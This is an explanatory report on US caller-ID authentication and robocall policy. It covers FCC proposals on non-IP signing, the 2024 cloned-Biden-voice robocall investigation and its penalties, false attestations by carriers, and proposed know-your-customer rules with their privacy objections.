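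The receiving company can still learn something from a missing signature by considering the call's route. If the TNS figures are right, about 15 percent of calls between the largest carriers are unsigned, so a missing signature there is somewhat suspicious. Between smaller carriers, missing signatures are normal and mean very little. A company could treat unsigned calls more strictly on routes where it has good reason to expect a signature, and the FCC's latest proposal applies this idea to calls that arrive over IP.

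### Replacing the old links

Replacing the non-IP links would let the existing signatures travel the whole way, and the FCC calls this the best solution. INCOMPAS wants the agency to prioritize universal IP connections between phone companies, and the Cloud Communications Alliance, another industry group, asked it to seek comment on a fixed date for converting every network. The FCC replied that a general conversion deadline was outside the scope of its proposal at the time.

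The FCC has mostly tried to make conversion easier instead. In March 2026 it adopted an order that removes some of the paperwork for changing networks and retiring copper lines. According to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted R&O Modernizing Networks and Services* (2026), the order also ends a process that let connected phone companies object to such changes, though carriers must still give public notice of them.

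Two further steps are only proposals. The FCC's *Advancing IP Interconnection* (2025) would remove old rules on how established local companies connect with competitors, which the agency thinks may hinder efficient IP connections. An FCC fact sheet gives December 31, 2028, as the proposed end date for those rules. The February 2026 proposal on payments between carriers would end the remaining access charges, which one carrier pays another for handling its calls, and have each company recover its costs from its own customers.

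The main dispute is over who pays. Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs* reports that rural carriers support the change but told the FCC that they cannot bear a disproportionate share of the cost while larger carriers get the benefits. Their complaint has some force, because a rural company can modernize its own equipment and still receive unsigned calls if the larger carrier that connects it to the rest of the country uses an old link. Mondaq's *Industry Groups Weigh in on Non-IP Call Authentication* (2025) describes comments that raise this problem and ask for rules to divide the costs fairly.

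### Sending the token around an old link

While the old links remain, phone companies could send the token by another path, a method called out-of-band signing. The daughter's company would sign her call as usual and also upload the token to an internet server called a call placement service. The call would cross the old link without its token, and a company on the other side would download the token and match it to the call. Her mother's company would then see the original A from the daughter's company.

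ATIS has published two versions. In the 2021 version, several servers share tokens, so a company can download a token from a different server than the one that received it. In the December 2024 version, each pair of companies joined by an old link agrees on a server. The servers then don't need to share tokens, but a token reaches the end of the route only if every company with an old link along the way takes part.

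A third ATIS standard, from 2022, is in-band, meaning it carries some of the same information inside the old network's signaling. The older format has no room for the usual proof that the signer is trustworthy, so neighboring companies have to guarantee this to each other by contract. A call that crosses three old links between different pairs of companies would need three such agreements.

In April 2025 the FCC proposed to conclude that workable methods now exist for authenticating calls on non-IP networks. It would then end the continuing extension for those networks and require companies either to convert to IP or to adopt one or more of these methods by a fixed date. According to Mondaq, some commenters supported requiring adoption of a non-IP method within 18 to 24 months.

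Large carriers object. TransNexus' *Reply comments on FCC proposed rules for non-IP SHAKEN* summarizes the position of USTelecom, a trade association for broadband and phone companies. USTelecom argues that the methods have many shortcomings, that some of their advocates would not have to install them, and that voluntary solutions already satisfy the TRACED Act. Other critics worry about server security and the privacy of call records. TransNexus rejects these criticisms, but it sells out-of-band signing and would gain from a mandate.

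The strongest objection is probably that the equipment would be temporary. In 2022 NCTA, which represents cable companies, argued that a mandate would weaken the incentive to convert to IP. A company that had just paid to make its old links work with signatures would have less reason to replace them and less money to do so. But the non-IP extension has now lasted more than five years past the 2021 deadline, and waiting for conversion also has a cost. The FCC estimates that wasted time, nuisance and fraud from robocalls cost the US economy $13.5 billion in 2020, though that total doesn't show how much of the harm better signature coverage would prevent.

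The FCC still described the proposal as pending in May 2026.

### Refusing unsigned internet calls

That month the FCC proposed a stricter approach, alongside new measures for overseeing the companies that sign. It has three connected parts:

- A phone company could not deliberately send a call over a link that drops signatures if it was technically able to use one that keeps them.
- Companies in the middle of the route, other than gateway providers, would have to sign any unsigned call that reached them over a non-IP link before passing it on over IP.
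- These companies and terminating providers would have to block a call that displayed a US number and reached them directly over IP without a signature. Calls to 911, calls to the 988 crisis line and other public safety calls would be exempt.

The blocking rule would not apply to a call that arrived over a non-IP link. It depends on the signing rule because a call that had crossed a non-IP link earlier might reach the terminating provider over IP unsigned through no fault of the caller. If the company just after the non-IP link signed every such call, a call that still arrived over IP unsigned would probably have passed through a company that broke the rules. The FCC says it would presume such calls are unlawful.

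This could raise coverage quickly, but it would restore less information than out-of-band signing. On the call from Tampa, the second wholesale carrier would add its own signature, which could carry only a C attestation. Her mother's phone company would learn where the call came off the old link, and investigators could start there instead of at the end of the route, but the original A would still be lost. If the FCC adopts the rule, the share of signed calls could rise without more calls arriving with evidence that the caller has a right to use the number.

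The proposal could also push dishonest companies to connect only over older TDM links, if the rules block unsigned calls over IP but let them through over TDM. The FCC raises this problem itself and suggests that the routing ban may be needed as well. But a ban on deliberate routing requires proof of intent, and a company with no IP connection to the next carrier could claim that it had no other option. The agency has asked whether it should drop the intent requirement. It declined to adopt a similar ban in 2020, when it did not want to interfere with call routing so early in the rollout.

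The Voice on the Net Coalition (2026), which represents internet calling companies, fears that a blocking requirement would stop lawful calls sent over old links. It wants any such requirement to wait until the conversion to IP is complete, and it wants a quick way to correct mistakes. The FCC's exception for calls that arrive over non-IP links addresses part of this concern. But if a carrier in the middle fails to add the required signature, the next company would still have to block a lawful call because of that carrier's error. Waiting for full conversion, however, would delay the rule until old links could no longer excuse a missing signature, and no law yet sets a date for the conversion.

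Comments on the May proposal were due on August 10, 2026. The coalition counted at least eight FCC robocall proceedings then pending, including the one on IP connections, and asked the agency to combine them into a single new proposal. Doing so would probably delay any signing rule further. The FCC has adopted some other robocall rules, but Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* describes them as covering which internet phone companies can get US numbers directly.

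## The cloned Biden voice calls of January 2024

Delivering more signatures intact helps only if their claims are true. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded message in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. The calls displayed the number of someone who had nothing to do with them, and a phone company, Lingo Telecom, had signed thousands of them with an A-level attestation. The case is unusually well documented because the FCC subpoenaed most of the people and companies involved.

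### From a script to 9,581 calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered the calls. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs what he did, largely from emails, texts and an interview with him. On Friday, January 19, he asked Voice Broadcasting, a robocall company, to place about 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made the voice with ElevenLabs, which runs its speech generator on its own servers. He sent back two versions at 10:13, and Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

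Kramer wanted the calls to display a New Hampshire number, because he thought people there would be more likely to pick up, and he wanted the number to belong to someone in the campaign to write in Biden's name. In federal election filings, he found the treasurer of a political committee behind that campaign, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. The treasurer's cell phone account was in their spouse's name, and one woman who got the call saw that name on her screen. Kramer had supplied only the number, so the name probably came from a database lookup.

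With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a closing sentence telling people to call the same number if they wanted no more calls. Kramer had asked for the calls to start at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday, and the first puzzled voter called the treasurer at about 6:17. By 7:12, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls. It used equipment from Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership, and Life passed the calls to originating providers, including Lingo.

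### An A on the customer's word

Lingo's records showed 3,978 calls from Life that day, all of which Lingo had given an A-level attestation. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) states that Lingo's only evidence that Life could use the displayed number was a one-page, check-the-box form that Lingo had drafted itself. The form was dated July 2, 2021, two days after the main signing deadline. In it, Life certified that it would identify its own customers and had a verified association with any number a call used, including numbers that Lingo had not supplied. Lingo relied on this form to give all of Life's calls an A.

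Lingo did not independently check the number, so its A-level attestation relied on a promise from Life. Life was carrying calls for Voice Broadcasting, which had got the number from Kramer.

Lingo gave the FCC two explanations that are hard to reconcile. In February 2024 it said that a switch had "inadvertently" signed the calls with an A. Five weeks later it said it had verified the number through its contract with Life. The FCC could not tell which account was accurate.

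The second explanation had some basis in the signing standard, which accepts a business agreement as possible evidence. The FCC answered that a blanket agreement cannot shift the whole duty to the customer. Brendan Carr, then a commissioner and now chairman, voted for the notice but warned against "rulemaking through enforcement", or punishing companies for breaching obligations that no existing rule sets out. The law firm Cooley (2024) likewise wrote that the case raised questions about what carriers must do to check calls from third parties. Carr had a point, since the standard is vague about how much checking is enough. But it is hard to see how a form that would have covered any number could verify the customer's right to use this one. In May 2026, under Carr, the FCC proposed adding the attestation levels and the requirements for meeting them to its own rules.

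The FCC says the false A made receiving companies less likely to block or flag the calls. This is plausible, but the FCC gives no measurement, so the size of the effect is unclear. Lingo knew who Life was, so the correct grade would probably have been a B, which many legitimate calls also carry. The calls also displayed a real local number and were over within an hour, which gave call analytics little time to react. To stop the calls, Lingo would probably have had to refuse any number that Life could not show a right to use.

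Even that might not have stopped the whole campaign. Lingo's 3,978 calls were about 42 percent of the 9,581 that Life reported, and the FCC does not say which companies originated the rest or how they signed them. Lingo's share is also uncertain. On May 15, 2024, shortly before the FCC issued its notice, Lingo said it had actually given an A to 13,235 calls from Life that displayed the treasurer's number, which is more than Life's total for the campaign. The two companies may have counted different things, such as repeated attempts to reach the same voter, but the FCC did not have time to check the new figure and left it out of its calculations.

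### How investigators found Kramer

The magician said Kramer had assured him that nobody could trace the call because the number was spoofed, but the FCC had Kramer's name 17 days after the calls went out.

| Date in 2024 | Days after the calls | What came out | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 22 | 1 | The message was fake and the number spoofed | The White House and the treasurer |
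| January 25 | 4 | ElevenLabs had probably generated the voice | Audio analysis by Pindrop, a voice security company |
| By January 27 | 6 | ElevenLabs had banned an account over the recording | ElevenLabs |
| By January 31 | 10 | Lingo had originated many of the calls and had received them from Life | Traceback |
| February 7 | 17 | Voice Broadcasting had sent the calls for Kramer | Life's answer to an FCC subpoena |
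| February 23 | 33 | The magician had made the recording for Kramer | The magician, speaking to NBC News |

Kramer publicly accepted responsibility on February 26.

Investigators identified Kramer through the traceback and then a subpoena to Life, without relying on the audio. The Industry Traceback Group, the consortium the FCC designated to trace illegal calls, identified Lingo, Lingo identified Life, and Life identified its sister company and that company's client. The FCC does not say whether the call signatures sped up the tracing. They could have, because Lingo's signatures identified Lingo even though their attestations were false.

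Officials acted quickly once they had the companies' names. On February 6, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop originating illegal robocalls and told all other US phone companies that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if it did not fix the problem within 48 hours. New Hampshire's attorney general sent Life a cease-and-desist order the same day.

Audio analysis identified the tool before traceback identified any company. Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, named ElevenLabs four days after the calls. According to Fortune (2024), Pindrop removed background noise and silence, cut the recording into 155 quarter-second segments, and compared them with samples in its database. Its conclusion was less definite than the headline, since NBC New York quotes the company as finding a 99 percent likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs or from a text-to-speech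 system "using similar components". Pindrop sells this kind of analysis, so it had an interest in a confident answer, but the magician's account later supported its finding.

Other detectors did worse. Bloomberg News obtained a copy of the recording from the attorney general's office and ran it through ElevenLabs' own classifier, which, according to Fortune, put the likelihood that the company's software had produced it at 2 percent. Other tools identified the recording as a deepfake but could not identify what had made it. PolitiFact tried the same recording on four detectors, and an expert it consulted said he could not recommend any audio deepfake detector then available.

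ElevenLabs' classifier may have failed because the copy had passed through a phone line or because Voice Broadcasting had added a sentence in another voice, but both explanations are guesses. ElevenLabs still found an account to ban within six days, presumably by using its records of what customers had generated, which a hosted service can keep. The account probably belonged to the magician. If so, the records would have led investigators to him first, and to Kramer only if the magician talked or handed over his emails. The FCC cites Pindrop's analysis and the magician's interview, not ElevenLabs' records, to support its finding that ElevenLabs made the voice.

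### The settlement, the trial and the unpaid fine

The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls the agency had verified. The FCC had no established penalty for a false attestation, so it used the $1,000 figure from its spoofing cases. In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million, half the proposed amount (WBUR, 2024).

According to Telecompetitor, Lingo also agreed in the settlement to give a call an A-level attestation only when Lingo itself had supplied the number to the caller. It further agreed to check each customer's identity and line of business against independent records, and to accept traffic only from companies that have strong robocall controls and respond to tracebacks. The attestation condition is stricter than the industry standard. It would have prevented the false A in New Hampshire, but a business that gets its numbers from another company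 can no longer get an A from Lingo, even with good documentation.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, applied the same $1,000 per call, and doubled the total because the misconduct was intentional, egregious and harmful. The offense was displaying a false number with intent to defraud and cause harm, so Kramer could have committed it using a human impressionist's voice instead of a clone. The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence of his intent and as one reason for the higher penalty.

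Kramer never contested the fine, and he has said he won't pay it. The FCC cannot force him to, so on December 3, 2024, it referred the case to the Justice Department. The FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), an annual report to Congress, lists ten such referrals since 2018 and records no further step in Kramer's case. Neither agency collected any fines or penalties under the robocall and spoofing statute in 2024.

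New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that the defense argued the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a straw poll that the national party had not sanctioned. The defense also argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate. These arguments were about whether the election laws applied, and Kramer admitted arranging the calls.

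Kramer testified that he had meant to warn the country about AI. That fits his statement to investigators that he had picked the treasurer partly for their media contacts. But he stayed silent for weeks, texted the magician "shhhhhhh" with a link to a news story, and, according to the magician, asked him to delete their emails.

The League of Women Voters and three New Hampshire voters filed a civil suit against Kramer and the three companies in March 2024. They dropped their claims against Lingo by agreement a year later. According to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025), Life and Voice Broadcasting accepted a court-approved plan to keep such messages off their systems. Kramer never appeared, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true without a trial and ruled against him.

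The magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) explains that the acquittal did not block the suit, because the civil claims arose under different statutes and needed less proof. It recommended $7,500 for each of the three voters, all of whom had realized the call was not from Biden and voted anyway. The Center Square (2025) reported in November that Judge Steven McAuliffe had adopted the recommendation. The judgment also permanently bars Kramer from running deceptive robocall campaigns that intimidate voters, and the League of Women Voters says it ends the case.

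### Where a watermark could have made a difference

Suppose ElevenLabs had watermarked the recording, the watermark had survived editing and the phone line, and detectors had been available to anyone. Any account of what would have happened is inference, and it depends on who would have checked for the watermark and when.

Voice Broadcasting had the best opportunity to check the audio for a watermark. Kramer emailed it the file on Saturday, so it had a copy that had not passed through a phone line at least 18 hours before the first call. One check would have covered all 9,581 calls. A watermark would have shown that Biden had not recorded the message himself, and the company could then have asked Kramer for proof that Biden or his campaign had approved it. If it had refused to go ahead without proof, Kramer would have had to find another company at short notice.

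Voice Broadcasting could have asked about the voice without a watermark. Kramer, a consultant, had sent it a message in the voice of a sitting president, with instructions to display a stranger's cell phone number, and the company had edited the recording. Kramer later said that the company had no knowledge of his plan. An automatic detector that held back marked files might have caught what the staff missed or ignored. But without a rule requiring such a detector, a company that did not ask about the voice might not have checked for a watermark either. The FCC did not confirm until February 2024, after the calls, that its restrictions on artificial voices cover AI-generated ones.

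Lingo was in a worse position to check for a mark, because it signed the calls before there was any audio to examine. It would have had to monitor its customers' conversations after people picked up, which raises privacy problems. Since every call played the same recording, Lingo could still have stopped part of the campaign by detecting the mark in the early calls and blocking the rest. The calls went out at roughly 170 a minute. If they were evenly spread and Lingo had been the only originating provider, detecting the mark and cutting off Life within ten minutes would have prevented about 7,900 of the 9,581 calls. Checking the number would have been simpler and could have prevented all the calls that went through Lingo.

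The voters' own phone companies could also have scanned for the mark, but they could have warned voters only after the voice had started talking. Voicemail is more promising because a company could check a stored message before anyone listens to it. Kramer had asked for the calls to go to answering machines as well as live listeners. Later in 2024, Pindrop announced that it had built its deepfake detection, which does not rely on watermarks, into the systems of YouMail, a company that monitors consumer calls for robocalls. A watermark detector could presumably run in the same place. It would also flag lawful synthetic speech, so the company would need some other reason to block a call.

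A watermark would mainly have saved investigators time. They could have used it to identify ElevenLabs on January 22, three days before Pindrop did, and with less doubt. If the mark had also carried an account number, and ElevenLabs had answered at once, they might have reached the magician before the polls opened on January 23, about two weeks before a subpoena response identified Kramer. The watermark would not have recalled any of the messages, and voters did not need it to learn that the voice was fake, because the White House had said so on January 22.

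## Illegal calls that carry the highest attestation

Lingo's A-level attestation on the fake Biden calls was false, and such lapses are not rare. In 2025 a consultant for the American Bankers Association examined 12,900 illegal calls that displayed the numbers of well-known companies, and more than half carried an A or a B. The signatures on such calls can be valid because the signature check doesn't test whether the attestation is true.

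An illegal call can receive an A because the signing company didn't bother to check the number, because it couldn't check and gave an A anyway, or because the caller had rented the number and the A was accurate. Stricter checking of numbers would not stop illegal calls from rented ones.

### Signing without checking

An attestation is improper when the signing company hasn't met the conditions for the grade it gives. The clearest evidence is calls that display an invalid number, presumably one that is not in service or could not exist, because no caller can have a right to such a number. The FCC quotes TNS figures for the first half of 2025, when smaller carriers gave an A to 57 percent of their calls with invalid numbers and "certain top tier carriers" gave one to about 8 percent of theirs. These As are hard to explain as honest disagreements about paperwork, since checking the numbers against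 a list of valid ones should have caught them.

Some of the companies responsible are probably careless and may give an A to everything a customer sends, as Lingo did with Life Corporation's calls. Others work for the scammers. The American Bankers Association (2026), in comments to the FCC with other financial trade groups, wrote that most illegal calls start inside the United States because illegal callers have typically set up their own US phone companies. Once someone answers, a second internet call connects that person to a scammer overseas. Requiring such a phone company to know its customer would not make its attestations more honest, because it already knows who the customer is.

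The association describes one company that went from no calls in July 2025 to more than 136 million by September, most of them illegal. The company shared a Delaware address with about a hundred other entities, and its entry in the FCC's robocall database listed a Pakistani phone number. The association doesn't say what attestation level the company gave its calls, but the case shows how quickly a new company can put huge numbers of fraudulent calls on the network.

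### Companies that can't tell who is calling

Other signing companies lack the information they need, because the customer got its numbers elsewhere or a reseller stands between the company and the caller. Both gaps can affect the same call, and the FCC believes that scammers use them to hide who they are.

Phone numbers also change hands through resellers. In a March proposal on how companies distribute numbers, the FCC (2026) reported that most of its robocall investigations had involved resold numbers. In one case, a group selling car warranties used resellers to get more than a million numbers and placed over five billion illegal calls in early 2021. Staff at Maine's utility regulator told the FCC that some wholesalers claim not to know what happens to all the numbers in their blocks.

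Robocalls in the fall of 2025 show how little a B can mean. Callers posing as a large US bank played a recording about a declined purchase, in one version for $328.99, and gave a number for the bank's supposed fraud department. The American Bankers Association's comments put the total at 15 million calls, but the weekly estimates in the same comments add up to about 13.5 million, in six waves. In the largest wave, 5.3 million calls in the week of November 10, more than 80 percent of the calls carried an A, and one large phone company was responsible. Three other waves totaled 7.7 million calls, which large companies also signed, mainly with Bs.

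A B attestation claims only that the signing company can identify its customer, so those Bs may have been accurate. If they were, each of these companies could have immediately told investigators which customer the calls came from, although that customer may only have been a reseller.

### Rented numbers

A caller who rents a number from the company that places his calls can get an A without anyone making a false statement, and the call can still be fraudulent. When the FCC proposed to treat calls with an A as unlikely to be spoofed, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) and two other groups argued that even these calls are not always safe, because callers can rent numbers for temporary use.

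A scammer who rents numbers can't display the real number of a bank or a victim's daughter, although he can pick one with a local area code. The fake bank alerts suggest that a rented number is often enough. Each recording named the bank and gave a callback number, which changed from wave to wave, but a victim who believed the recording didn't need to recognize the number.

Frequent number changes also help callers get past call analytics, which rely partly on a number's history. According to the bankers' association, scammers may take hundreds of thousands of numbers, use them briefly, return them and ask for new ones. The association sees no legitimate reason to use a number so briefly, and it asked the FCC to clarify that existing rules forbid the practice. That request suggests the rules are at least open to argument. The FCC's March proposal also covers the practice, under the name "number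 cycling".

Callers can also get real numbers in bulk through prepaid mobile service. In September 2025 the Secret Service dismantled a network in the New York area with 300 servers and 100,000 SIM cards, the chips that link a phone to a mobile account. Each active card has its own number, so a mobile company would be right about the number if it gave the card's calls an A.

### What the estimates count

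Four estimates come up repeatedly in the debate over attestation, and they measure different things.

| Source | Calls counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American Bankers Association | 12,900 signed calls in 2025 that spoofed 47 large firms | More than half had an A or a B |
| TNS | Calls with invalid numbers, first half of 2025 | An A on about 8% from certain large carriers and 57% from smaller ones |
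| Numeracle | Illegal calls | 48% had an A |
| ZipDX | Illegal calls that ZipDX analyzed | 25 carriers accounted for 80% |

The bankers' sample is the best documented. It covers calls from January 1 to December 18, 2025, that displayed any of 206 toll-free numbers belonging to 47 banks, payment networks, retailers and healthcare providers. The association's main text gives the share of sampled calls with an A or a B as "more than half", while a footnote gives 80.2 percent. Both can be true, but it is odd that the main text uses the weaker figure. The share among all spoofed calls would be lower, because the consultant included only calls with attestation data, which leaves out spoofed calls that arrived unsigned.

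A bigger problem is that the association combines the two grades. A provider vouches for the caller's right to the number only when it gives an A, so only the As were necessarily wrong, and the total can't be used to work out how many there were. The association also doesn't explain how its consultant chose the calls or established that they were spoofed. In August the American Bankers Association (2026) added a consultant's much larger estimate of 9 million illegally spoofed calls with a signature, but that total covers every grade, including C.

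Numeracle, which sells caller verification, told the FCC in a letter that 48 percent of illegal calls carry an A attestation. The FCC repeats the figure without describing a method, so its reliability is hard to judge. It warrants some caution because another figure in the same letter seems to have changed meaning from its source. Numeracle wrote that 93.4 percent of robocall traffic from the most prolific robocall signers carried an A. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2025* (TransNexus, 2025) gives the same percentage, but for all calls those companies signed, including calls that were not robocalls.

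In ZipDX's data, 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of illegal calls and 45 carriers for 90 percent. The FCC's robocall database listed 10,872 phone companies in April 2026, so the worst 25 would be about 0.2 percent of them. The bankers' sample can be consistent with this, even though 302 companies signed its 12,900 calls, because a handful of those companies could have signed most of the calls. If ZipDX is even roughly right, removing a few dozen companies would prevent more illegal calls than making thousands of others slightly more careful, at least until the scammers found replacements.

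### How much an A lowers the odds

Numeracle's figure is the share of illegal calls that had an A attestation. Someone deciding whether to trust a call needs the reverse, the share of calls with an A that are illegal. The two can be very different, because most calls are harmless and many harmless calls have an A.

TransNexus' data for August 2026 allow a rough calculation for robocalls. Out of every 100,000 calls that its customers received, the figures work out as follows:

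| Attestation | Calls | Share that were robocalls | Robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33,800 | 1.6% | About 540 |
| B | 5,700 | 3.8% | About 220 |
| C | 8,000 | 7.8% | About 620 |
| All three | 47,500 | 2.9% | About 1,380 |

About 39 percent of these robocalls had an A attestation, but only 1.6 percent of the calls with an A were robocalls, a lower rate than for calls with a B or C.

An A roughly halves the odds that a call is a robocall, where the odds are the chance that it is one divided by the chance that it isn't. TransNexus puts robocalls at 3.2 percent of all calls, which gives odds of 0.032 / 0.968, or about 1 to 30. For a call with an A, the odds are 0.016 / 0.984, or about 1 to 61.

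The 3.2 percent figure is uncertain because TransNexus doesn't say whether "all calls" includes unsigned ones. The figure appears under a heading about signed robocalls, so it may cover only signed calls. The rate for the three grades combined is 2.9 percent. The difference could come from unsigned calls, or from the roughly seven percent of calls that arrived signed but are missing from the breakdown by grade. If the starting rate is 2.9 percent, an A multiplies the odds that a call is a robocall by 0.54 instead of 0.49, which is still roughly half.

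If the 3.2 percent does include unsigned calls, the calls outside the three grades had a robocall rate of about 3.5 percent, which is lower than the rate for B calls and less than half the rate for C calls. In that case, a phone company would often be wrong to treat an unsigned call as worse than a signed one.

Halving the odds that a call is a robocall helps a phone company that combines many clues, but it isn't enough to identify robocalls on its own. Suppose other evidence, such as a burst of very short calls, already makes it 50 percent likely that a call is a robocall. An A would lower that only to about 33 percent. The real drop is probably smaller, because this calculation assumes that an A is as informative on suspicious calls as on ordinary ones, and the companies that bring in the most suspicious calls may give out As freely. TransNexus tracks the ten signers with the highest share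 of robocalls among their signed calls, and in August 2026 they gave an A to 71 percent of the calls they signed.

These figures also cover robocalls rather than fraud. Some robocalls are legal, and a scammer who dials by hand isn't making a robocall. The effect of an A attestation on the odds of fraud could be larger or smaller than its effect on the odds of a robocall.

The signer's identity is probably a better clue than the grade. TransNexus recommends that receiving companies include each signer's record in their call analytics, and ZipDX's finding supports this. An A from a company whose customers rarely cause trouble deserves more weight than an A from one of the 25 carriers on ZipDX's list. The system's designers hoped it would work this way. However, this approach depends on receiving companies acting on bad records, and it does little about a company that is only a few weeks old.

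### Who gets paid and who loses the right to sign

Phone companies have a financial reason to give A attestations freely. Numeracle told the FCC that originating companies are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Callers want an A because it makes blocking less likely and can earn a green checkmark on some phones. If a company insists on proof before giving an A, the caller may switch to one that doesn't, which the American Bankers Association calls "carrier-shopping". The people who answer the calls and their banks bear the losses from a false A.

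The companies further along the route also earn money from the traffic. In its comments on an earlier proposal, the NCLC cited SK Teleco, a provider whose scam robocalls led to numerous tracebacks. The companies that carried the calls learned from each traceback where the calls had come from, yet according to the NCLC they kept accepting SK Teleco's traffic.

The Governance Authority is supposed to counter these incentives by revoking the service provider tokens of companies that break its rules. STI-GA's report for 2025 shows what the revocations were for:

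- 99 companies lost their tokens because they hadn't paid their fees, and 40 of them later paid and got them back.
- 99 lost them because they hadn't supplied the revenue data used to set the fees, and 20 of those had got them back by the end of the year.
- Seven lost them after the FCC deleted their entries from its robocall database.

The authority told FCC staff that it had permanently revoked tokens on its own initiative only for unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It has revoked others in response to FCC enforcement. It has also approached companies after complaints about improper attestations, but those companies fixed the problem and either kept their tokens or got them back.

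The authority has good reason to investigate before revoking a phone company's token, because a wrongful revocation would leave the company unable to sign for any of its honest customers. In December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 phone companies' entries from its database. The authority found only 52 companies that might also hold tokens, and several of those turned out to have another valid entry or quickly filed a new one. But the risk of wrongful revocation doesn't explain why years of complaints about false attestations led to so few permanent removals.

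Revocation may also fail to keep a company out. The Industry Traceback Group reported that a few companies kept signing calls after their certificates were revoked. Others seem to come back under new names, and the group has found sets of providers that appear to be the same business. Starting again is cheap, since the smallest companies pay the authority only $450 a year in fees.

Oversight is weaker still for the Certification Authorities, which issue the certificates. The FCC knows of no Certification Authority that the Governance Authority has suspended or removed. One closed in 2025, but its new owner made that decision for business reasons. FCC staff have heard that certain Certification Authorities issue a disproportionate share of the certificates used for improper attestations, but the agency has only anecdotes so far and has asked for evidence. It also found no policy on conflicts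 of interest for a Certification Authority that shares an owner with the phone companies it serves. The Governance Authority appears to be strict with newcomers, as several organizations applied to become Certification Authorities in 2025 and none passed its review.

### Proposed checks on customers and phone companies

In spring 2026 the FCC proposed three sets of changes. The March proposal deals with phone numbers, the April one with customers, and the May one with phone companies and the attestations they give.

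The April proposal would make a vague rule more specific. Originating providers must already take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep customers from making illegal calls, including knowing who those customers are, but the FCC has never spelled out what that involves. CyberScoop quotes Carr, the FCC's chairman, as saying that some companies "do the bare minimum". The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) asks whether companies should have to collect a name, a physical address, a government ID number and a second phone number from every new or renewing customer before providing service. High-volume customers would also have to say what the calls are for and give the internet addresses they will call from.

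The FCC modeled its proposed rules on similar ones that banks already follow. Providers would keep the records for four years after a customer left and check them again if warning signs appeared, according to DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026). The FCC also proposed penalties for each illegal call. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026) notes that the FCC is considering some protection from liability for companies that use effective AI tools to vet customers.

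The May proposal is more demanding, because it covers far fewer parties. The United States had about 471 million retail phone connections in mid-2024, but only the 10,872 companies in the robocall database. Before a phone company accepted calls from another one, known as its upstream provider, it would have to:

1. collect details of the business, including its finances and anyone who owns 10 percent or more of it
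2. check its entry in the robocall database, its token and any FCC enforcement against it
3. verify the information, which includes speaking to an owner or manager and looking for signs such as a shared mailing address or stock photos of supposed staff
4. keep watching its traffic for illegal calls and improper attestations
5. refuse or end service if there were reasonable grounds to think it was passing on illegal calls.

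The same proposal would tighten the rules for assigning grades. A signing company could show that a customer had a right to a number by having assigned the number or, in some cases, by relying on a delegate certificate from the company that did. It could no longer rely on a customer's general promise, as Lingo did. When a reseller deals with the caller, the reseller would choose the grade, since it is the one that knows the caller. The Governance Authority would have to vet companies before giving them tokens, collect information from traceback investigators and analytics firms, and act on it without waiting for a formal complaint.

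These rules would help most with companies that are careless or lack information, and less with a phone company that scammers own, which could lie about its customer checks as easily as it lies about numbers. Numeracle argues that originating companies can't be trusted to vet their own customers, whatever the rules, because they profit from the calls. The duty to vet upstream providers partly addresses this by giving the next company on the route a reason to cut the scammers off. But that company earns money from the traffic too, so much depends on whether the FCC punishes companies that ignore the scams. The bankers' association supports the proposals and has asked the FCC to set aside enough staff to enforce them.

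Stricter vetting could also hurt honest companies, because a large carrier might use a vague suspicion as an excuse to drop a smaller rival. To prevent this, the FCC would require carriers to have objectively reasonable grounds and give five business days' notice before cutting off another company. But a robocall campaign can end within that time. Four of the six waves of fake bank calls lasted two days or less, and a fifth lasted four.

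For rented numbers, the customer checks would mainly help after an illegal call has been made, by giving investigators a name, though a scammer could still use a stolen identity or a front company. In the March proposal, the FCC also asks whether to limit resale to a single level, so that a number could pass through one reseller but not a chain of them. INCOMPAS (2026), some of whose members compete in this market, argues that the FCC has no authority to set such a limit.

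### Privacy objections and where the proposals stand

The April proposal would apply to ordinary people as well as call centers, and this has drawn the strongest opposition. *16 Groups Warn FCC’s New ‘Robocall Plan’* (Bode, 2026) quotes a letter to the FCC from sixteen groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They argue that the ID requirement would endanger the anonymous phone use that protects whistleblowers, journalists and survivors of domestic violence. They write that a person fleeing an abuser should not have to create a record "that leads back to ..." to get a phone. People without a home or standard ID might struggle to get a phone at all.

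The groups also object to the amount of sensitive data that phone companies would have to store. A breach at T-Mobile in 2021 exposed Social Security and driver's license numbers of about 77 million people, and the proposal would require thousands of companies, including small ones with little money for security, to keep government ID information. Scammers could use IDs stolen in a breach to pass the new checks.

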